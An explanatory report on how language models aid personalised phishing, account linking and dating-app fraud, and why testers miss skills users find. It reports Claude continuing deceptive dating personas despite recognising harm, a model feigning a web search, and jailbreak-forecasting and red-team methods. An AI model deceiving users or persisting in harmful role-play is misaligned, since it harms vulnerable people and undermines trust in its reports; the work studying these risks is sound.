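The better-known conclusion, that AI performed "on par with human experts", has much weaker support. The two click rates are almost identical, but with groups this small, the true rate for the AI emails could be about 26 points lower or higher than the experts'. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large difference. They would have needed about 770 people in each group to show that two methods with click rates near 50% are within five points of each other.

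The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote one email for their whole group. It had to appeal to both biologists and business students, while Claude could mention each person's own work. An expert who spent half an hour on every recipient might have done better. Among the people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

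The software's research was accurate and sufficient for 88% of its targets. For another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and for 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had stated where they studied or worked, which helped the software identify them even when their names were common. Students and academics also tend to have public pages about their work. A retired person with a common name would be harder to find.

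Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked a link or claimed their gift within a week. Some of the others may never have opened the email, so the click rate among people who read it was probably higher. But the participants had just signed up for a university study and were expecting emails related to their field. An offer of research work would look less natural to most of the public.

Having people correct the emails took more effort than full automation and brought no measurable benefit. Checking and correcting took 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, about 92% less than the 34 minutes of manual work. The researchers changed the text of 48% of these emails, mostly by a word or two, and corrected the research for only 8%. A year earlier, studies such as *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) were still comparing the two approaches with GPT-4 as the writer, and several studies from that time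 found that models needed human help to match experts.

The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates for the same 101 people, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Field tests since then

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal details make people click, in a much larger experiment on about 7,700 people. They were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) by the IT company Fame Systems. The researchers searched using only email addresses and had a model write emails from the results. The security company Phishing Tackle reports that the personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

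With this many participants, chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Czybik and colleagues also gave the software less help than Heiding's team did, since their participants didn't fill in a form about their field of work. But a university email address usually contains a surname and always identifies the employer. A private address made of a nickname and a birth year would give a search engine less information to search for.

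"Nearly tripled" is a ratio, so it could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 30%. It also doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, where the AI emails got about 4.5 times as many clicks as the spam, because the two teams used different generic emails for comparison.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen report that AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of 108 senior volunteers (about 12 people, 95% interval 6% to 18%). The result shows that these emails can work outside a university. The rate is about a fifth of that found among students, but this doesn't show that older people are more careful, because the emails and recruitment methods differed.

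Text messages may work differently because they give a sender less room to build a story. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in August 2026), a pilot study, compared messages that GPT-4 and student volunteers wrote to the same 25 people. Each person ranked 12 messages by how convincing they were and marked the point above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'.

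Francia and colleagues call that difference uncertain, and the students were novices working under time pressure. The participants also knew they were judging deceptive messages, and people who say they would click may not do so in practice. Two other findings from the pilot are more useful. Messages about someone's job tempted people more than messages about hobbies or social media posts, and participants did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or GPT-4 had written a message.

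Researchers often choose such indirect measures for ethical reasons. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), some participants rated three model-written emails and others rated three real phishing emails from an industry database, with two harmless emails mixed into each set. This avoids deceiving anyone in their own inbox, but it measures how suspicious an email looks to someone asked to judge it, and many people who click on a phishing link never judge the email at all.

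### Connecting one person's accounts

The university experiments mostly involved people who publish their work under their own names. Linking a person's accounts matters more when that person keeps parts of their life separate. For example, a nurse might use her real name on a professional site and a nickname in a forum about debt. A scammer who links the two accounts knows where she works and why she might answer an offer of a cheap loan.

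Anthropic tested this skill in its September 2026 work on military targeting. It had a model generate WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook content for imaginary people, set among protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The tested model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into categories such as targets of interest and their close associates. There were 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The harder ones had sparser evidence or more accounts.

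Anthropic scored both parts by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose ten pairs of accounts belong together. A model proposes eight links and gets six right, so its precision is 75%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is about 67%. A model that linked every account to every other would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would also be low.

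Claude Mythos Preview did best at linking accounts. The highest possible score is probably below 100% because some of the generated accounts contain too little evidence to connect. Kimi K3, the downloadable model that also did well at locating people, roughly matched the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the imaginary people were more careful about what they revealed.

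A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read them and much longer to analyse them. Mythos Preview produced its complete assessment in about 11 minutes.

This is better evidence of speed than of accuracy with real accounts. Anthropic admits that the generated posts are repetitive and sound artificial, and it treats the results as a comparison between models. If an imaginary person kept using the same phrases, their accounts could be easier to link than a real person's.

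Real platforms also have far more accounts to confuse. If a method wrongly matches only one pair in 10,000, comparing one account with a million others still produces about 100 false matches. A scammer could write to all of them for a few dollars. False matches would be much more serious if the police used the method to decide whom to arrest.

### Why ordinary people become worth targeting

A swindler's expected return from one target depends on three numbers:

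expected return = chance of success × average amount taken − cost per target

Heiding and colleagues split the chance of success into the chance that someone clicks and the chance that a click leads to a payment. They found no credible figure for the second, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35%. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the average payment.

At the experts' click rate, each email brings in 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73. The researchers assume each email takes half an hour of work, which costs $17.28 at the average US wage and $2.74 at the average Russian wage, so a scammer paying either wage would lose money. An automated email brings in about the same amount and costs five cents, plus roughly a minute of a person's time.

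Most of a swindler's costs come from the people who never pay. On these assumptions, he has to write to about 79 people to find one victim. If he does the research by hand, he spends 39 hours on the other 78. The table shows the resulting break-even figure, the average amount he must take from each victim to cover his costs.

| Method | Cost per target | Break-even amount per victim |
|---|---|---|
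| By hand, US wage | $17.29 | $1,360 |
| By hand, Russian wage | $2.75 | $216 |
| AI and a minute of human time, US wage | $0.63 | $49 |
| AI and a minute of human time, Russian wage | $0.14 | $11 |
| AI with no human time | $0.05 | $4 |

Swindlers have always found it worthwhile to spend half an hour researching a finance director who can approve a $50,000 payment. Someone with $150 in the bank wasn't worth that much time, even to a swindler earning Russian wages, but he is worth targeting if the research costs only five cents. Phishing Tackle similarly explains that targeted messages used to be so expensive that they went mostly to finance directors and system administrators, while everyone else got a generic warning about a full mailbox.

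This conclusion doesn't depend on the students' very high click rates. If only 5% of people clicked, the fully automated break-even figure would rise to about $43, still well below $136. The cost estimate also looks sound, since the larger German experiment had a similar cost per message.

The comparison with human work is less fair. Heiding and colleagues count half an hour of expert time for every recipient, although one expert email served the whole group in the experiment. Half an hour divided among 24 people is 75 seconds each, close to the minute they count for the AI. Automation therefore saves little time when one good email suits all the targets, such as students at one university, but a great deal when the targets have too little in common for that.

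The estimates also leave out the work of turning a click into money, so they probably overstate profits, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. But that work doesn't restore the old protection, because a scammer does most of it only after someone clicks. If collecting the money costs him $50 per victim, he pays that once for every 79 people he writes to and keeps $86 of the $136.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the software takes 260 hours, or about $16,120 at an engineer's wage. At Russian wages and the median conversion rate, a gang would need to target about 10,200 people to recover this cost. That number falls to about 2,900 at a higher conversion rate and rises to about 54,000 at a lower one. This rules out casual swindlers unless they buy the software from someone else. The researchers warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

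### A network of dating apps

The clearest real case so far relied more on conversation than on research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The apps were advertised as fully human.

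Users, mostly in the United States judging by the studio's targeting, saw about three AI personas for every real person and had no way to tell them apart. After a limited number of messages, they had to buy more with in-app coins. The real people were paid workers who handled what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, so that users would believe the AI personas were real too. Another model suggested replies for these workers to send.

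Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, an average of at most 94 per user. At one minute per message, the same work would have occupied about 490 people full time. The studio also did not need to research its victims, because they came to the apps themselves and presumably told their matches about their lives, as people on dating apps do.

Refusals did very little to stop this. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, including when users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

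Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with other AI companies, whose models had written suggested replies and made profile pictures. In 2025, Anthropic had found a smaller operation, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating-app messages for other scammers. The new case was much larger but used no new technique. The studio used none of Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, so the operation didn't require the newest models.

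Anthropic gives no figure for what the users lost. Some of the 25,000 may have used up their free messages and left, while others may have spent hundreds of dollars on coins. The case therefore shows how many people such an operation can reach, but not how much it harms them, which is harder to measure.

### From clicks to crime figures

A click doesn't always lead to a loss. The browser may block the page, the victim may become suspicious when asked for a password, or the bank may stop the payment. If clicks led to losses at the borrowed rate of 2.35%, a 54% click rate would mean that about 1.3% of recipients lose money. Nobody has shown that this rate applies to fraud, so the true share could be several times higher or lower.

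Models can also help stop fraudulent messages before anyone clicks. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it recognised 97% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught all nine of the expert-written phishing emails but only 81% of the everyday ones. Because the test included only 18 legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%, which would be too high for a company to keep using the filter.

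BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the German experiment, recommends making people's public information harder to connect and including personalised attacks in staff training. It also advises organisations to assume that such messages will still compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage an intruder can do from one.

Official complaints are an obvious place to look for a surge in crime caused by cheap personalised fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, so AI can't explain most of the rise. For 2025, Francia and colleagues cite 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing and $215.8 million in losses. Complaints fell by about a third in the two years when models became good at personalised fraud.

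The fall doesn't prove that AI has made no difference. A swindler who replaces a million crude emails with 100,000 convincing ones might cause fewer complaints and larger losses. People who fall for a fake romance or investment may report it under another heading, and many victims report nothing. The text-message pilot also suggests that victims can't reliably tell whether a model wrote the message. Still, these totals don't support the claim that AI has caused a wave of phishing.

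The same figures are some reason to doubt the economic estimates. Losses in 2025 averaged about $1,130 per complaint, roughly eight times the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assume. People probably complain more often about large losses, so the average theft is likely to be smaller than $1,130. But if the average were that high, research by hand would already have paid well at Russian wages, and automation would matter less in making ordinary people worth targeting.

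### Why phishing falls between the lists

Governments and developers have long recognised that models can write phishing emails, but they usually treat this as a cybersecurity problem. In October 2024 the White House called for better evaluations of models' ability to carry out "phishing and other cyberattacks", in the words of Heiding and colleagues. The developers' safety frameworks mostly concern what happens after an intruder gets in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' cyber thresholds. Amazon's and Microsoft's, for example, cover finding software vulnerabilities and attacking important systems.

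Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their main example. They propose estimating cyber risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which a change to one alters the probability of the others. If models wrote more convincing messages, the estimated success rate of attacks would rise, and better filters would lower it. But the threshold at the top of their diagram is whether attackers are outpacing cyber defence, which fits poorly with frauds in which victims transfer the money themselves.

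Anthropic's threat report follows a similar division. It puts a Russian espionage group's phishing under cyber operations, describing it as the way into government email accounts. The same section includes a French-speaking criminal's online shop for stolen payment cards, because he got much of his data by breaking into companies. Only the dating apps appear under scams and fraud, although all three cases involve deceiving or stealing from individuals.

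Meta is an exception in treating fraud as something that can be severe enough to list. Its 2025 framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, includes "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale, long-running scams under cybersecurity. The matching scenario requires a model to automate a scam from start to finish, including winning the victim's trust and moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for such services. The dating network might not have met that description, because it still needed people for the video calls.

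## Why do users find skills that testing teams miss?

A developer's testers know the model well, can use versions without its safety restrictions, and are paid to look for problems, but users can still find things the testers never reported. Some are behaviours the testers did check for, but they are so rare that the test was too small to show them. Others are skills the model would show at the first request, but no tester makes that request. A bigger test can reveal the rare behaviours, but it reveals these skills only if it includes the right requests. The exploration gap, the difference between the range of uses a testing team tries and the range users try, explains only the skills that no tester asks for.

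### A rare behaviour in a small test

Suppose a model gives in to a certain kind of harmful request in a fraction *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a test of *n* attempts finds nothing is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To put an upper limit on *p*, testers usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate could also be zero, and testers can't tell which from the trials.

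The same calculation applies to OpenAI's test of its email-reading agents, in which all 16,600 malicious emails failed. If each email counts as an independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 180 in a million.

Larger tests lower the ceiling on the failure rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations with older models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Before checking how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, they predicted that it would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more, the ceiling that 3/*n* gives for 100,000 clean conversations. A billion uses at that rate would still produce 30,000 failures. Williams and colleagues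 acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

### Forecasting the worst case

Testers can learn more from a clean test than that the model passed, because some failed requests come closer to producing harmful output than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these differences to predict failures that had not yet happened. It measured each request's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would produce the harmful output if someone sent the same request repeatedly. A request that fails 99 times in 100 looks safe when a tester sends it once, but its elicitation probability is 1%.

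Jones and colleagues then looked only at the riskiest requests. They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each score was. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that these points should fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of requests.

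In this invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the number of zeros in the odds:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 requests is likely to include one with a one-in-ten chance of working.

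Small risks also add up across requests. If 100,000 people each send a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. But forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

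Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that used complete answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one request would work more than half the time.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down. That works only if the pattern continues. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used the method on real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

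One cause Schwarzer and Niekum identify is that the small test lacks a certain kind of request. In an experiment they built to show this, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were of an especially strong kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the weaker prompts is a poor guide to the strong ones. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can overcome this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They propose retraining the model until its worst cases follow the line, which made the forecasts in the password test far more accurate.

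Other researchers make rare failures more common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, this can estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 trials of the ordinary model with no failures would only rule out rates above 0.6%. Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, blend a model with a less safe version of itself and extrapolate back to the original. On one small model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing.

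All of these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already named and can score. They suit questions such as how often a model can be tricked into writing a fake bank notice. They're of little use for discovering that a model can work out where a photograph was taken, since it does that openly whenever somebody asks.

### A reliable skill that nobody asks about

A team that asks a model for scam letters 10,000 times gets an excellent estimate of how the model responds to such requests, but learns nothing about what the model can do with photographs. Another 10,000 requests for letters wouldn't help. When a skill works at the first attempt, finding it depends on how many kinds of task the team tries.

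The table repeats the earlier calculation with people in place of trials. It compares 50 testers with a chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly users. It assumes that people get their ideas independently and that everyone who thinks of a task tries it.

| People who would think of the task | Chance that all 50 testers miss it | Users who try it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 60 million |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 12 million |
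| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.995% | 1,200 |

Hiring more testers helps most with moderately rare ideas. With 500 testers, the chance of finding a one-in-1,000 idea rises from 5% to 39%, but the chance of finding a one-in-a-million idea is still only 0.05%.

### Estimating what nobody has tried yet

It may seem impossible to estimate how many kinds of task are missing from a log of past tasks. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they haven't yet caught. A standard tool for this is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

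chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ (items whose kind appears exactly once) ÷ (all items)

This works because any item in the log could have been the last to arrive. If it had been, it would have been new only if no other item in the log was of the same kind. The share of such one-off items is therefore a good guide to how often new kinds are still arriving.

Suppose a log contains 2,000 tasks, and 300 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next task is of a new kind is 15%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the margin of error, which here is about 11 percentage points either way with 95% confidence. With a million tasks, the margin would shrink to about half a point.

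This estimate applies to what users will discover only if the log is a random sample of what users do, which a tester's log isn't. If a team plans ten categories and runs 200 tasks in each, no kind appears only once, so the estimate is 0%. That figure results from the team's plan, which users don't follow.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as one kind of request. A log may look complete if "locating a photograph" is a single kind, but the same log may contain many kinds that appear only once if beaches, bedrooms and street corners are counted separately. To estimate unseen skills rather than unseen requests, the evaluators also need a way to check that the model did each task correctly.

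A developer with a large random sample of real conversations could meet these conditions reasonably well. The result would be a useful warning about how much of users' activity its tests had never covered, but would not show how dangerous that activity was. Unseen kinds of activity that made up only 0.1% of use would still account for a million conversations in a billion.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version of the estimate to what models know. The researchers asked each model for 20 mathematical theorems, repeated the request 30,000 times, checked the answers against reference sites and merged duplicates. OpenAI's GPT-4o named 702 different theorems and was estimated to know 1,189. The older GPT-3.5 named more, 868, but was estimated to know fewer, 1,064. Counting only what a model has shown can therefore rank two models in the wrong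 order.

GPT-4o named 702 different theorems in response to requests for 600,000. Models asked the same question repeatedly mostly return common answers, so repeating it is a poor way to find rare ones. The estimate also predicts only how many more theorems the model would name if Li and colleagues kept asking for them. It can't show that the same model also recognises street corners.

### How much time do testers get?

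Testers often have little time to try unusual ideas. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays an April 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI's testers had days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. TechBriefly (2025) attributes the account to eight people, each either OpenAI staff or an outside tester, and reports that testers found GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. It doesn't name those capabilities, but a test of a few days would have ended before anyone found them.

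METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also had "relatively little time" with o3, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it had compromised on safety. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes called their 2024 findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet preliminary because time and resources were limited, as quoted in *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

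None of these accounts gives the number of testers, so the 50 in the table above is only an illustration. Fifty people working 40 hours a week have 2,000 hours between them. If each tried a different kind of task every 15 minutes, with no overlap, they would try 8,000 kinds in a week.

Careful measurement is slow, which limits how many skills a testing team can cover. CeSIA cites an evaluation of AI research skill in which the human comparison group alone spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks, or about 81 hours per task. When testing takes this long, a team can measure a few skills well or many superficially. A safety framework that requires solid evidence about biology and cyberattacks pushes the team towards measuring a few.

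By 2026, OpenAI could replay hundreds of thousands of conversations, using computing power to relieve some of the pressure on testers' time. This helps most with behaviours that an automated grader can recognise, but someone still has to think of an unlisted skill before anyone can write a grader for it.

### Are users really such good explorers?

The table overstates users' advantage in several ways. Most users ask for much the same things, such as help with emails and homework, so their requests aren't a random sample of possible uses. They also copy each other. In 2025, when users began sharing ChatGPT's impressive guesses about where photos were taken, many of the people who tried it next had presumably seen someone else's post.

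Repetition among users weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because only one person needs to find a reliable skill. Suppose 1.2 billion users repeat each other so much that they have only as many independent ideas as 1.2 million people would. We would still expect about one of them to think of a task that occurs to one person in a million, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%.

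Testers are also more inventive about misuse than the average user, since that is their job. But for a team of 50 to have an even chance of finding an idea that only one user in a million would think of, each tester would have to be about 14,000 times as likely as a user to think of it. A virologist could plausibly have that advantage on a question about viruses, but it is much less plausible that a tester would have it on an idea that depends on having worked in a pawnshop or grown up in a particular valley.

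Users are much worse at knowing what they have found, because they often can't check an answer. Suppose 1,200 people each ask a model to guess which city a stranger lives in, and the model is right 5% of the time. Sixty of them get a correct answer. If those who realise the answer is correct post about it and the others say nothing, the model will look almost infallible. Even in Anthropic's careful test of home location, some of the closest guesses were mostly luck.

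A single user may also have revealed a photograph's location to the model without noticing, for example by leaving the GPS data in the file. A public claim of success is therefore a good reason to run a test, but it is weak evidence by itself. Testers with 1,000 labelled photographs can find out within a day or so whether the model has the skill, which thousands of screenshots cannot establish.

Some discoveries never become public. A man who uses a model to find his former partner's address has no reason to post about it, so users may know about a skill for some time before the developer does.

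### What automated testers add

Developers increasingly use one model to test another, which makes it easy to run many trials, but it is less clear how much variety this adds. In the forecasting study, for example, the 100,000 requests for each substance all came from the same kind of instruction to a single model, and they differed in wording but had the same aim.

Results can also depend heavily on how the software generates its prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their estimates varied substantially with the model whose vocabulary they used to build the prompts, because each vocabulary led them to a different region of possible prompts. They also point out that ordinary automated attacks concentrate on prompts that work, so these attacks show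 how a model can fail but not how likely that failure is.

Replaying past conversations is a cleverer approach because it uses the variety of real users' requests. Williams and colleagues report that it would have caught a new behavior in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. No tester would have had to think of this behavior in advance. The method is less dependable for estimating how often a behavior occurs. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

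Replay has larger gaps for these skills. The researchers left out conversations with file attachments, which probably excludes most questions about photographs. They also left out Temporary Chats, which someone with something to hide might well prefer. Their graders looked for prohibited content and for misaligned actions such as deceiving the user. Correctly telling a stalker where a picture was taken would count as neither, unless the rules prohibit the answer.

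Replaying old conversations also can't reveal abilities that the old models lacked. Before chatbots could read images, nobody asked them where a photograph was taken, so replaying those conversations would not have tested that skill. Williams and colleagues make the same point about new features, and recommend other kinds of testing for the risks they bring. One possibility is software that invents new kinds of task rather than rewording old ones.

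### What users bring with them

Some skills appear only when a person supplies the right material. CeSIA describes how researchers at Google DeepMind gave the Gemini model a grammar book and dictionary of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers in the Indonesian part of New Guinea. Gemini could then translate a sentence from Kalamang into English, although it had almost certainly never seen the language in training. A tester without the grammar book would have concluded that the model couldn't translate Kalamang.

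Stalkers and swindlers often have personal or local knowledge that testers lack. A man stalking his former partner knows her friends, her habits and the sort of street she would choose, so he can give the model better clues than a tester could and recognise a correct guess. A swindler who grew up in a small town knows which builder everybody uses and how that builder writes to customers. If he asks the model for a fake invoice in the local dialect, he is testing a skill that a team in California would struggle to grade.

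Motivated users are also more patient. A tester with 15 minutes for each task moves on after three failures, whereas someone obsessed with one person may try every evening for a month. Barnett and Thiergart's standard requires evaluators to find whatever attackers could. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs who have few resources, partly because evaluators can work with unrestricted models. That advantage largely disappears when anyone can download the model, and it matters less when the amateur's strength is knowing the victim.

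### When the idea isn't rare

The exploration gap is a good explanation for skills that depend on an odd idea or on private knowledge, but a poor one for the privacy skills that researchers have already measured. Many people have looked at a picture and wondered where it was taken. If even one person in 20 would think to ask a model, a team of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one who would.

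Attribute inference is an even clearer example. Staab and colleagues published their Reddit study of it in 2023, but three years later the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol still had no score for the skill. Adding more imaginative testers would not have changed that, because the idea was already in print.

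## How long after release are hazardous skills discovered?

Staab and colleagues published their study of attribute inference about seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that did best in it. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, users took about a day to notice how well it could identify where photographs were taken. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Staab and colleagues made careful measurements, while o3's users were showing off results online.

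### Four dates

The discovery lag is the time between a model's release and the first public demonstration of a skill it already had. Two other dates are easy to confuse with that demonstration, so it helps to define all four:

- Release is the day the general public can first use the model.
- The first public demonstration is the first time somebody openly shows the model using the skill.
- The first controlled measurement is the first test on cases with known answers that reports the failures as well as the successes.
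- The first safeguard is the developer's first change to make the skill harder to misuse.

| Skill and model | Release | First public demonstration | First controlled measurement | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference, GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | No known date |
| Naming the city in a photo, GPT-4V | 25 September 2023 | Same day, by OpenAI | Before release | No known date |
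| Locating a photo precisely, o3 | 16 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | No known date |
| Recognising an author, Claude Opus 4.7 | Shortly before 17 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | None known | Possibly 28 May 2026 |

For o3, the first demonstration came one day after release and the first measurement 11 days after. For GPT-4, both dates come from a paper by Staab and colleagues, though they note that other researchers had already mentioned the threat in 2023. They also tested newer models, such as Llama 2 and Claude 2, so the lag for those is shorter.

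Every demonstration date is the latest that the discovery could have happened, because people who misuse a skill have little reason to announce it.

The starting date is also debatable. OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, in 2022 but didn't release it widely until September 2023, so the company had at least nine months to examine the model first.

### The o3 episode

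OpenAI's (2025) safety report on o3 is dated 16 April. The model could crop and transform images and search the web while it reasoned. On the afternoon of 17 April, BGR (2025) described a viral trend of users giving o3 photos and asking where they were taken.

OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-4V, for the same skill. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that, on public sets of photographs, the model usually could not narrow the location further than the city. OpenAI concluded that this made it less likely that anyone could find a person's precise location with the model alone. The company also knew that users would try this, because some of the requests it sampled from a three-month trial with more than a thousand users asked where a picture was taken.

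*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's report on o3 concentrated on jailbreaks, deception, cyberattack, and biological and chemical misuse, and left out location privacy. OpenAI may have tested o3's ability to locate photos without publishing the result. The company already had a test for this skill that it could have rerun, so if it didn't test o3 for it, the reason wasn't a failure to anticipate the risk.

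o3 may also not have been the first model with this skill. OpenAI released other models that could read images in the nineteen months between GPT-4V and o3. One of them may have been able to identify a street from an image without anyone noticing that it could. If so, the true lag is many months, and the single day in the table shows only how quickly people noticed the skill in o3.

The early evidence came quickly but was rough. Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 Street View pictures of people outside private homes, and it placed 60% of the pictures within a mile of the true location. They tried several prompts on each picture and kept the most accurate answer, which a stalker couldn't do without already knowing the address. Because the pictures came from Google Maps, some might also have been in o3's training data.

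Other early tests were smaller. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round contest in which o3 won only two rounds but narrowly beat a strong player on points. The player also planted false GPS data in a picture, and o3 detected that the Bangkok coordinates didn't match the Andean scene. TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* reports mixed results. The model failed to identify a bookshop, and it could locate a selfie with a blurred background no more precisely than midtown Manhattan.

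### Author recognition with Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper keeps private tests for new models and reveals each one when a model passes it. On 17 April 2026, in a post that SFist (2026) reproduces, she announced that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed one by identifying her as the author of 1,000 words of her unpublished writing. Earlier models given this test had generally named someone else.

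Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that 125 words were soon enough for the model to identify her as the author. She got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, so her account details probably didn't reveal her identity. Her date for the discovery is more reliable than most because she had been asking earlier models the same question. A week before, Opus 4.6 had attributed one of the texts to another writer.

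Two other journalists reported similar results. Opus 4.7 recognised Megan McArdle from as few as 124 words of a eulogy, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers was also identified from part of his 2019 book. His result is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the model's training data.

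The evidence is less clear for people who aren't well known. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. On 18 April he reported that Opus 4.7 could reliably name him from two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online. The next day, he added an update to the version on the forum LessWrong, saying that his success rate had fallen from at least 90% to about 15% for reasons he couldn't explain.

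Other forum users disagreed about whether the skill was real. Opus 4.7 correctly named some of them but mistook others for better-known writers. Some tests may have leaked information to the model, since custom instructions carry over into Claude's incognito mode, and one user found their approximate location in the model's instructions. Another user warned that people whose tests failed might not bother to post.

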